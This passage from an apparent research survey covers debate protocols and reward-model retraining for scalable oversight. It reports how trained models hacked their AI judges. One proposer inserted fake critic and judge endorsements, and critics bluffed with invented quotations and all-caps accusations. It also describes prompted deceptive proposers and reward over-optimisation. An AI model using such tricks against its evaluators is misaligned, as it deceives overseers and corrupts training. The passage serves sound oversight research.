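The other proposed patch has both debaters write their final statements at the same time, so neither can adapt its statement to the other's. It has no obvious use in the two-turn version, where the critic has to read the solution before attacking it. In the four-turn version, the proposer would write its rebuttal while the critic writes its closing attack.

When both sides write their closing statements at the same time, neither can respond to the other's, but a critic can still save its objection for the end. A critic that agreed with the solution in its first turn can reverse itself in its closing statement, when the proposer has no objection to rebut and does not know that one is coming. Ethan Elasky, a debate researcher and former competitive debater, makes a similar point in a comment on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post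 responding to a presentation of this project. Elasky writes that simultaneous speeches give both sides equal information but may still encourage them to save arguments for the end.

The judge also has to read one speech after the other. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had the judge read the critic's speech second even when the two speeches were written at the same time. Developers could randomize the order, or ask for a verdict in each order and average the two.

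Debate training has used simultaneous turns before. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used them on questions about long texts, and its judges grew more accurate as the debaters improved at winning. But each debater had an assigned answer to defend, so the result provides little evidence about a critic that only has to attack.

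Elasky suggests two additions to stop debaters from holding arguments back. The first is Barnes and Christiano's old rule of paying to continue, which would let a proposer pay to answer a last-minute attack. The second would require each side to make its full case in its first speech and afterwards raise only points that respond to something new.

American school policy debate has a similar rule. According to the post, speakers may not introduce new arguments in their closing speeches, and the side defending the proposition speaks both first and last. If the judge enforced it, the rule would prevent the critic's late reversal. It would also encourage a critic to list every conceivable objection in its first turn, in case one proved useful later. Human debaters under time limits already do something like this, speaking at around 300 words a minute to fit in as many arguments as possible.

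Elasky sees such contests mainly as a warning, because the most competitive formats have ended up with hardly any rules beyond speaking times and assigned sides. Another commenter adds that extra roles and rules make a protocol harder to analyse in theory and may reduce the benefit of self-play.

Wells and colleagues write that it is unclear whether patching can produce a robust protocol or leaves researchers "playing 'whack-a-mole' as subtler failures surface". They had begun to experiment with changes to the game when they published, but no results for either patch seem to have appeared by early December 2026. In runs published in August, Google DeepMind dealt with an overpowering critic more bluntly, by limiting how much it could write.

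## A word limit that stopped judge hacking at Google DeepMind

In August 2026, a month after Wells and colleagues reported their study, Kenton and colleagues published one in which the critic also learned to hack the judge. Once they limited the length of the critiques, the judge's verdicts stayed stable throughout training. This is the clearest case so far of a patch that lasted a whole training run.

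### The training game

The model in training belonged to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class and had already learned from example answers. It played both proposer and critic, with a different prompt for each role. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller public model that stayed fixed throughout training. On its own, the judge solved about 66% of the problems. The larger model started slightly below that and soon overtook it, so for most of the run a weaker model was judging a stronger one. Kenton and colleagues expect developers to work this way, using each generation of models to judge the next.

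The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. The researchers used the correct answers to measure accuracy but not to compute rewards, except in a comparison run that used RLVR. They held back half the problems for testing.

In each debate the proposer wrote a solution, the critic attacked it, and the judge gave eight independent verdicts on whether the final answer was correct. The proposer's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. If six of the eight favoured the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Averaging reduces the effect of the judge's random mistakes, but not of a bias that affects all eight verdicts.

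The main comparison was plain RLAIF, in which an AI judge supplies the reward and there is no critic. One solution from late in such a run shows how the proposer fooled the judge. In the problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile in order during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of letters 1 to 7 are left, because it assumed that letter 9 always comes next. But letter 9 may arrive at any point in the afternoon, or the secretary may have typed it before lunch. If k earlier letters are left, there are k + 2 possible orders, and summing over every set of remaining letters gives 704. The proposer padded its solution with remarks in the voices of the critic and the judge, including one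 that the critic "can't find flaws". The judge repeated the faulty reasoning and accepted the answer. During these runs, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

### Limiting the critic

Kenton and colleagues suspect that heavy optimisation against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something prevents it. They added the critic to prevent this, but the critic was optimising against the same judge. In preliminary runs, its critiques grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem.

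Kenton and colleagues attribute this to verbosity bias, the judge's tendency to find longer text more convincing. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the most common form of reward hacking is exploiting a preference for certain writing styles, especially for length.

The patch limited each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The prompt stated the limit, and a critic that exceeded it lost reward in proportion to the excess. The limit did not apply to the proposer's solution or to either player's private reasoning. The critic could therefore search for errors at any length, but had to choose what to tell the judge.

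Verdicts and accuracy remained good under all three limits, and the training curves were similar. In one debate with a 100-word limit, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers, and gave the expression's value at a boundary. The critic explained in only about 70 words that no three positive numbers reach that boundary, and the judge rejected the solution. In another debate, the critic claimed that a correct solution contradicted itself about a special case. The judge reworked the algebra and dismissed the objection.

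The limit did not make the critic honest. It often conceded early in training that a solution was right, but rarely did so by the end. Its quibbles about ambiguous wording, such as whether the numbers had to be real, sometimes won a few of the eight verdicts but seldom a majority. In their post about the study, Kenton and colleagues describe critiques in bold type and capital letters that insisted on a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw", and they concede that this looks like judge hacking. At 150 words the critic grew more aggressive and occasionally dominated, although the proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

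The word limit reduced the gain from exploiting the judge's weakness but did not remove the weakness. The limit presumably stops working at some point above 150 words, but the researchers have not reported where. They describe the runs without a limit in only a few sentences, so the size of the improvement is also unclear.

### What a short critique leaves out

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may keep a critic from fully explaining a subtle error, so the judge may accept a flawed solution. A critic can point out in a hundred words that a theorem does not apply, but perhaps cannot show a weaker judge why. This would probably be worse for a long research report than for a competition problem.

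This was harder because the judge had to rule on the final answer alone, and a solution with a bad step can still end in the right number. So even after the critic had exposed a flaw, the judge might have to solve the problem itself, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. A longer critique could do more of that work, but it would also give the critic more room to mislead.

A system can also learn to exploit its judge while staying within a length limit. *CoRe* (2026) describes a model that rewrites people's queries for a video search service. The program that scored its rewrites favoured a broad range of keywords, so the model learned to add clauses covering several things a user might have meant, which it could do without exceeding the limit. When a rewrite did run over, the scoring program read only the part that fitted, so the excess went unpenalised. The developers had to add one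 penalty for length below the limit and another for exceeding it. Kenton and colleagues already penalised excess words, but their rules did not stop a critic from filling its 100 words with capital letters and accusations. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a general pattern in which correcting a single bias redirects optimisation pressure, and the critic's emphatic style may be an example.

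The patch was easier to develop because the researchers had the right answers and could see that accuracy collapsed without it. For tasks with no clear answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with smaller models and using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, in place of known answers. This could work as long as a more powerful judge exists.

### The gain in accuracy

The highest accuracy on the held-out problems differed by less than five points between the three methods.

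| Training method | Runs | Peak accuracy | Low end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF, no critic | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| RLVR, using the correct answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

RLVR serves as a rough ceiling, so the researchers ask how much of the gap between RLAIF and RLVR debate closed:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

This share is sensitive to small errors. It would be about 23% if debate's true peak were 73.7%, the low end of its interval, and about 66% if RLVR's true peak were 75.9%. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has a higher peak than RLAIF, but warn that this is overconfident. The calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, although attempts at a hard problem tend to all fail.

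### Why stable verdicts matter more

Comparing peak accuracy favours RLAIF, because only someone with the correct answers can tell when a run has peaked. Anyone else would probably train past the peak and end up with a worse model. Under debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak, so the stopping point mattered much less.

The researchers tracked the judge using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely its verdicts match the truth. It combines four counts: correct solutions accepted (TP), wrong solutions rejected (TN), wrong solutions accepted (FP) and correct solutions rejected (FN).

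MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The value is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Each hypothetical judge below assesses 75 correct and 25 wrong solutions.

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Share of verdicts that are right | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable | 60 of 75 | 5 of 25 | 80% | 0.54 |
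| Fooled by the proposer | 72 of 75 | 24 of 25 | 73% | 0 |
| Fooled by the critic | 15 of 75 | 1 of 25 | 39% | 0.19 |

The second judge's accuracy is almost as high as the first's, but only because most solutions are correct and it accepts nearly all solutions. Its low MCC shows that it is poor at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. MCC is positive exactly when Youden's index J is positive, which is the condition for training to favour correct solutions. The third judge's MCC is positive, so training with it still favours correct solutions.

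The judge's MCC fell steadily under RLAIF but remained stable for much longer under debate. This stability is stronger evidence for debate than the two-point gain in accuracy, because even a larger gain would be of little use if it disappeared before anyone knew to stop training.

Slower learning may explain part of the debate runs' stability. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which governs how far each step changes the model, by three quarters. Only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions, so the proposer had less opportunity to learn tricks in the same number of steps. The three RLAIF runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show how RLAIF would have fared at the lower rate. But slower learning can't explain all of the stability, because accuracy in the debate runs had time to reach a higher peak and level off.

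The researchers also checked whether the players were still improving by matching each with opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. The proposer improved for roughly the first 40% of the run and the critic for roughly the first 25%. They saw no clear cycling, in which players keep countering each other's latest trick without getting better. Once the critic stopped improving, it may also have stopped trying new ways around the word limit, so the rest of the run was probably a weaker test of the patch than its length suggests.

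### Weaker judges and misaligned players

Kenton and colleagues also tested a weakened judge. They turned off its private reasoning and kept its replies under fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. With no critic, the proposer hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic kept the verdicts more reliable and raised accuracy, and adding a rebuttal by the proposer improved both further. With the rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched the normal judge's without a rebuttal. In preliminary runs, a rebuttal had not helped the normal judge.

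Despite the word limit, the critic behaved worse when the judge was weakened. It mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed without a rebuttal. The limit seems to have worked in the main runs partly because the normal judge could check many of the critic's claims itself. This is worrying because the method is meant to oversee systems that the judge cannot check.

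In another experiment, the researchers told the proposer to give a wrong final answer and hide the mistake. At first it mostly obeyed, though it once wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. After training, its peak accuracy was close to that of a proposer with normal instructions, both with and without a critic. The researchers think solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. When they also told the critic to mislead a weakened judge, the proposer still recovered, but the critic kept inventing errors.

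The researchers call this a relatively mild test. Training can override a prompt that lowers the model's reward, but a tendency acquired in earlier training might be harder to remove. They left that case for later work.

In the experiments with correct labels, the critic learned to recognise good solutions but struggled to get the judge to the right verdict, which may partly explain why accuracy stayed below that of RLVR. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge rarely changed its initial answer, but they have not tested either explanation.

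In a run on only a fifth of the training problems, hacking developed faster. The RLVR model also did much worse on new problems than on its training problems, while the performance of a model trained to convince the judge dropped less. The researchers' explanation is that a judge's weaknesses tend to be the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A trick learned on a few problems may therefore work on many others, so a patch that leaves a small share of problems open to hacking could fail much more widely.

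### Changes that failed

Several other changes did not reduce hacking. When the judge saw two solutions and picked the better one, the proposer hacked it faster than in ordinary RLAIF. Making the proposer write short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, lowered peak accuracy and eventually led to worse hacking. In preliminary debates, allowing draws or using a fixed, untrained critic did no better than RLAIF.

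The poor result with a fixed critic seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's finding that optimising the critic added almost nothing. Arcadia suggests that a trained critic may become useful only after the proposer has learned to exploit an untrained one, and its best-of-N tests may not have applied enough pressure to reach that point. Best-of-N also selects answers to one question at a time, so it cannot teach a model a trick that works across many questions. Wu (2026) also reports in *RLAC* that critics trained alongside the model they criticise improved factual text and code more than fixed critics did. Training the critic looks worthwhile when the proposer is under heavy optimisation pressure, though the direct evidence from debate is preliminary.

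### Why Wells and colleagues saw judge hacking grow

Both teams trained one model to propose and criticise mathematical solutions, with a fixed judge, and the solutions improved in both cases. But the judge's verdicts got worse in the four-turn runs by Wells and colleagues, while they held steady in the main runs at Google DeepMind. The two set-ups differed in many ways.

| | Wells and colleagues, July | Google DeepMind, August |
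|---|---|---|
| Problems | Easy for the model at the start | Hard enough to leave room for improvement |
| Private reasoning | At most 768 tokens | No limit reported |
| Length of a critique | At most 768 tokens, roughly 500 to 600 words | 50 to 150 words |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debaters' own starting model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Turns in the debates compared here | Four | Two |
| Measure of the verdicts | Share that were right | MCC |

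In the main Google DeepMind protocol, the critic was rewarded only for rejections and had the last word, the two features that Wells and colleagues blamed. These features may lead a critic to attack everything, but evidently they do not always make the verdicts worse. The four-turn format did, however, give the critic one more trick, the late reversal.

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems, and easy problems leave a critic few real errors to find. In their debate runs, about a quarter of the solutions were still wrong at peak accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives some indirect support. In its tests with finished models, debate helped only when the critic was better at recognising correct answers than the judge was on its own. A critic can hardly have that advantage on problems the judge has already mastered,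 as the stronger judge used by Wells and colleagues had. But neither Kenton's team nor Wells's has trained on the other's problems, so this explanation remains untested.

The limit on private reasoning could have had a similar effect. A critic that cannot work through a solution is less likely to find a real mistake, but it can still use harsh language without doing any calculation. Neither team has reported changing only this limit.

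The evidence for the word limit is more direct because Google DeepMind ran debates with and without one, and the critic won on almost every problem only when there was no limit. Both teams also varied the judge's strength, and each time verdicts held up less well with the weaker judge. Neither the word limit nor the judge's strength rules out the other factors. The stronger judge used by Wells and colleagues was almost perfect at the start and still slowly got worse.

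Some of the contrast may come from the teams' different measures. When most solutions are correct, a judge that starts rejecting them loses much of its accuracy but may keep a positive MCC, like the third judge in the example. Wells and colleagues did not report MCC, so the two declines cannot be compared directly.

Limiting critiques to 100 words in the set-up used by Wells and colleagues would be an easy way to test whether critique length explains why the verdicts deteriorated. If the verdicts still got worse, the easy problems, the short reasoning and the weak judge would become more likely causes.

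## Adding debate rounds and choosing better judges

In both training studies, verdicts were less reliable with the weaker judge. At Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues found that an extra rebuttal helped only a judge they had weakened. In response, developers can add debate rounds or choose a judge better matched to the debaters. Neither patch changes what the players are rewarded for. Most of the evidence on both comes from finished models or from people, not from training.

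### Whether debate helps judges at all

The first tests of debate with people found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for the right and wrong answers to questions about science-fiction stories. Judges had 90 seconds to look at a story of about 5,000 words. They did best when they saw the quotations the writers had picked out but not the arguments. Neither argument responded to the other, so the researchers suspected that debate might need more turns.

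In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) then added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes, but found no gain from the extra round. When the scoring only mildly encouraged unsure judges to abstain, those who saw no arguments were right 74.8% of the time. Those who saw arguments were right 72.8% of the time after the first round and 72.2% after the second. The differences were not significant.

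The 84% accuracy that Michael and colleagues reported in 2023 came from a different setup, in which most of the debaters belonged to a university debating team. The judges could not read the story at all, but they could ask for more rounds in exchange for a small deduction from their score. Some should have done so, since in a third of the wrong verdicts the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy, so the debaters' skill probably mattered at least as much as the format.

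A year later, language models could debate well enough to help judges. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports that model judges who could not see the story were right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without one. Human judges were right 88% and 60% of the time. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Michael points out in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the AI judge agreed with the consultant about 90% of the time, which made consultancy look especially bad. The pattern held when Arnesen and colleagues repeated the comparison with a better-calibrated judge.

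These judges had a lot to gain from debate, because the debaters could quote a text that the judges couldn't see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tried nine tasks, including several where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task. On text questions with nothing hidden, whether debate also beat having the judge answer alone depended on the judge.

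| Judge, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as debaters | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the debaters' equal | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues thought that Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate and that Pro 1.5 had no stronger model to learn from. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy. They took this as a mildly bad sign, though they noted that trained debaters might make better use of later rounds.

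### Best-of-N as a test bench for patches

Best-of-N selection samples several outputs and keeps the one the judge scores highest. This shifts outputs in the direction training would, without changing the model. Anthropic used it in 2023 to check that debaters could become more convincing before running reinforcement learning. In 2026 Arcadia Alignment made it a method for comparing protocols, with separate control over how strongly each player is optimized to win.

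Suppose a model has written a pool of N solutions to one problem, and the judge has scored them all. Rank them from 1, the lowest score, to N, the highest. The proposer draws n solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and submits the best-scoring one. The chance that it submits the solution of rank r is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r−1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r. The second is the chance that every draw ranks below r, in which case the solution never came up. With a pool of 50 and ten draws, the top solution has a chance of

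1 − (49/50)¹⁰ ≈ 18.3%

compared with 2% for a single draw. A solution of rank 25 drops from 2% to about 0.03%. Adding up these chances over the correct solutions gives the proposer's accuracy. If the judge's favourites are correct, accuracy rises with n. If they are wrong solutions that look good, it falls.

The critic uses the same formula with the ranking reversed, because its goal is to find the critique that leaves the solution with the lowest score. Arcadia first calculates each solution's value against such a critic, and the proposer then selects among solutions by that value. A rebuttal adds a third layer. Once the pool exists, the researchers can recalculate the result for any amount of pressure on any player without drawing new samples.

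However, the pool costs roughly $500 a question, because 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique take about 52,500 model calls. The same money would have paid for about 200 training steps in the set-up of Wells and colleagues. The method is cheap only compared with training a frontier model, which few outside researchers could do.

### What extra rounds did under selection

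Arcadia used 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (programming-contest problems), ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles about how coloured grids change) and miniF2F-Lean (theorems to prove in the language Lean). The main debater, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had solved each question in more than 5% but no more than 60% of its attempts, so there was room to improve. The main judge was a smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B, which answered only "yes" or "no". The researchers used its probability of "yes" as the score.

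Without a critic, selection led to judge hacking on the programming problems, meaning that the proposer won more often but solved fewer problems. The same selection raised accuracy on the grid puzzles by about 20 points. Adding a critique reversed the drop in accuracy on the programming problems and reduced judge hacking on the Lean proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and grid puzzles but lowered it on Lean, where the proposer won more often with worse proofs.

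Extra rounds also add text, so for comparison Arcadia let the proposer use as much text for thinking as the longest debate contained. Debate still did better on programming and grid puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on Lean, possibly because a judge who cannot run Lean has to guess whether a cited lemma exists, and a confident rebuttal may sway the guess.

### Whether the critic needs optimising

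Choosing the critic's best attacks made no measurable difference to accuracy on any of the three sets, and neither did choosing the best rebuttals.

If that held in training, it would weaken the case for adversarial training, which rests on the idea that the critic must improve along with the proposer. Developers could train the proposer alone against a fixed critic, avoiding both the instability of training two players and the need to reward a model for attacking correct work.

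The experiment cannot settle this. Strong selection puts most of the weight on a few critiques, so the estimates get noisier where an effect should be largest. To save money, Arcadia also turned off the debaters' private reasoning, so critics worked out their objections in front of the judge. They often raised several false objections before reaching a real flaw, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them.

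The pressure was also limited, because selecting the best of ten can make any behaviour at most ten times as common. A trick that appears in one critique in a million would appear in no more than one in 100,000 after selection, whereas training could make it appear in all of them. Best-of-N can therefore reveal tricks that a model already uses fairly often, but is unlikely to reveal rare ones. A patch that fails this test is probably bad, but passing shows only that it works under mild pressure.

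A follow-up comment on Arcadia's post reports that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques improved accuracy a great deal, while selecting the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Averaging may be the better use of the same samples, since it reduces noise without favoring critiques that happen to fool the judge.

One of Arcadia's examples shows why that distinction matters. A program had to calculate the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a centre with two neighbours, its formula gives 6. A weak critique also gave 6 and reported no error, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique gave 4 as the right answer, and the judge lowered the chance to zero. The right answer is 5, because the walk takes one step out, one step back, and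 an average of three more to reach the other neighbour. The critic was right that the program was wrong, but it also miscalculated the answer, and the judge accepted its calculation.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

Elasky and colleagues tried to explain why debate helps some judges and not others. In their version, the critic examines the proposer's solution and decides for itself whether to agree. The judge, a weaker model from the same family, then rules on whether the solution is correct. The tasks were contest programming, the harder ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles and, added later, contest mathematics.

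Their measure is macro-F1, the average of a score for correct solutions and a score for wrong ones. Each score combines the share of those solutions that the judge identifies and the share of its verdicts of that kind that are right. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
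|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
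| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

In the first three rows, full debate beats consultancy by 14 to 16 points of macro-F1. The accuracy gains are smaller, about 11 points on the puzzles and 8 on programming. A simpler judge prompt halved the programming gain in macro-F1 to 7.3 points. The judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong solutions, an error that does more damage in training than rejecting correct ones.

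In mathematics, comparing debate with consultancy makes debate look more helpful than it was. Consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution, made every judge perform worse than seeing the solution alone. Compared with seeing the solution alone, full debate helped only the largest Qwen pairing, by about 5 points, and it made the smallest judge perform worse.

In their post about the study, Elasky and colleagues describe a capability threshold that varies with the task. Judges below it summarised the critic's argument instead of checking it, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check. The researchers reviewed a sample of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked for itself. On programming, gpt-oss-20B did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic and 16% to 31% with one. The judges in the first three rows of the table did so in 78% to 100% of cases,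 with or without a critic.

The threshold for benefiting from debate is not simply the judge's ability to solve the problem. Gemini 3 Flash gained a great deal from debate even though it could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, while gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of the programming problems and gained almost nothing. It also matters whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and in the two programming pairings that did not benefit, it was not. In each of the original five pairings, both conditions held or both failed, so the experiment cannot show which matters more.

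### A judge that follows the critic

Even the judges above the threshold may have checked less than the reviews suggest. The Qwen3.5-35B judge had a recall of 87.5% on solutions that the critic had assessed correctly and 46.6% on solutions where the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must come from harder questions, since a good critic errs mostly on those. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from the critic's superior ability, with the judge largely "rubber stamping" its opinion.

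Following the critic works well as long as the critic is honest, and in this study it had no incentive to be otherwise. Michael objected in the comments that the set-up is not adversarial debate and looks more like a grader with extra help, and Elasky and colleagues agreed that it is not adversarial. A judge that follows an honest critic would also follow one rewarded only for rejections, as in the runs by Wells and colleagues. Their proposed check before deployment, of whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims, would have to continue during training, because both can change as the critic learns.

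The critic's freedom to agree may also explain why extra rounds helped in one study and not in another. Elasky and colleagues found that full debate and a single critique led to the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases where debate helped. Arcadia found that rebuttals improved accuracy on similar tasks, but its prompts forbade the critic to concede. A critic that has to attack correct solutions will make false claims, which the proposer can usefully rebut. On this reading, rebuttals mainly counter false claims that result from the critic's incentives. Nobody has tested this explanation by changing only the critic's instructions.

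### People, panels and debaters who can change their minds

Results with model judges may not carry over to people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. They first induced a false belief about the subject in about half the judges. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not help. Without induced beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. People had far more room to improve, so the contrast does not show that they are better judges.

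Carro and colleagues also tried panels of judges. A weighted vote raised people's accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no panel of models improved significantly, even with more judges. Voting helps only to the extent that judges make different mistakes. If seven independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right about 87% of the time, but if they share every mistake, it stays at 70%. A trained debater would also look for mistakes that most of the panel shares.

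Another approach relies less on the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let two models that disagree look for the crux of their dispute and adopt the other's answer if persuaded. On expert-level questions where at least one model initially had the right answer, judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after standard debate.

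The benefit depends on the judge's accuracy. Suppose the two models agree on the right answer in 50% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 20% and remain divided in 30%, and the judge accepts whatever they agree on. A judge who guesses between the two sides would be right 50% of the time in debate and 65% of the time in this setup (50% + 0.5 × 30%). A judge who picks the right side 90% of the time would do better with debate, at 90% against 77%, because in this setup the judge can't correct the wrong answers the models agree on.

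Jiang and colleagues assume that the models reason in good faith, and say that both protocols are vulnerable if they do not. Training would make that assumption less likely to hold. If the reward depends on the judge's approval and the judge approves whatever both models agree on, the models can earn the reward most easily by agreeing.

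## Retraining the judge after each round of exploitation

In the debate experiments, the debaters learned to win against a fixed judge. In every set-up that Kenton and colleagues tried, a model trained directly on a language model's verdicts, with no opponent, learned to hack that judge. Developers can respond by retraining the judge on the outputs that fooled it, correctly labelled, and letting the model attack again. This builds the find-and-fix cycle into training and makes it easier to measure, because researchers can check whether each round of attack takes longer or does less damage than the one before.

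### The law of over-optimisation

The judge in such experiments is often a reward model, which has learned from examples to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a language model trains harder and harder against one. Human labels are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised language models against those, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell, which they call over-optimisation. For reinforcement learning, they fitted it as

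R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the model's answers have moved from where they started. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The coefficient α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly exploitation reduces it.

Now suppose developers split the distance into k equal rounds and train a fresh reward model for each. Adding up the rounds gives

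R = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The last term is the benefit of retraining. With d = 10 and β = 0.2, each doubling of the number of rounds adds about 1.4 to the score. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues expected it to fail once the rounds became too short. They also thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that the formula might not hold for models that can.

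### Four rounds of reward-model retraining

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the cycle four times. In each round, the current language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a seven-billion-parameter gold model chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a new, much smaller reward model on these choices, then optimised the language model against it for 6,000 steps.

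Over-optimisation shrank with each round. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the language model had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth, the score stayed positive at the same distance when the model restarted from its original state each round. But for most variants the gains began to level off after three rounds, and every variant still showed a little over-optimisation after four.

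The best variant pooled the comparisons from all rounds, so its last reward model had about four times as much data as its first. Part of the improvement may therefore come from having more labels of any kind. But a variant that used only the newest comparisons, and so never had more data than in the first round, also avoided the collapse. Labels on the latest model's outputs evidently help even when the amount of data doesn't grow.

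A better judge did not always repair the model that had exploited the old one. When training continued from the language model's previous state, the model over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. So patching the judge may require discarding the model that revealed the flaw, along with any useful skills it had learned.

Wolf and colleagues also ask whether the cycle should converge in theory. They call a reward model stable if optimising a language model against it and then retraining the reward model on the results leaves the reward model unchanged. A known theorem guarantees steady convergence to a stable reward model under certain conditions, including that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the language model's outputs. Reinforcement learning generally breaks that condition, because a slight change in reward can make a very different strategy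 optimal. Convergence is therefore not guaranteed, although the four rounds did move in the right direction.

Labels also buy less and less. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived how much true improvement M comparisons can support. If K is the KL divergence the model may use, the attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

With K large enough, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by about 40%, and raising it another 40% takes a trillion comparisons. Their experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, fitted this curve well, though a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. The derivation assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing which answers are good. Retraining instead gathers labels on the outputs that the last judge scored highest. This may be more efficient,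 but Aouad and colleagues leave that case open.

### Prover-verifier games

Reward-model retraining relies on exploits turning up in ordinary training, while a prover-verifier game devotes part of the training to finding them. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version developed at OpenAI using school mathematics problems with known answers. The judge is a small model called the verifier. A larger model, the prover, plays either a helpful or a sneaky role depending on its prompt. The helpful prover is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that do so.

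Each round has two phases:

1. The researchers train a new verifier, always from the same starting point, to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds.
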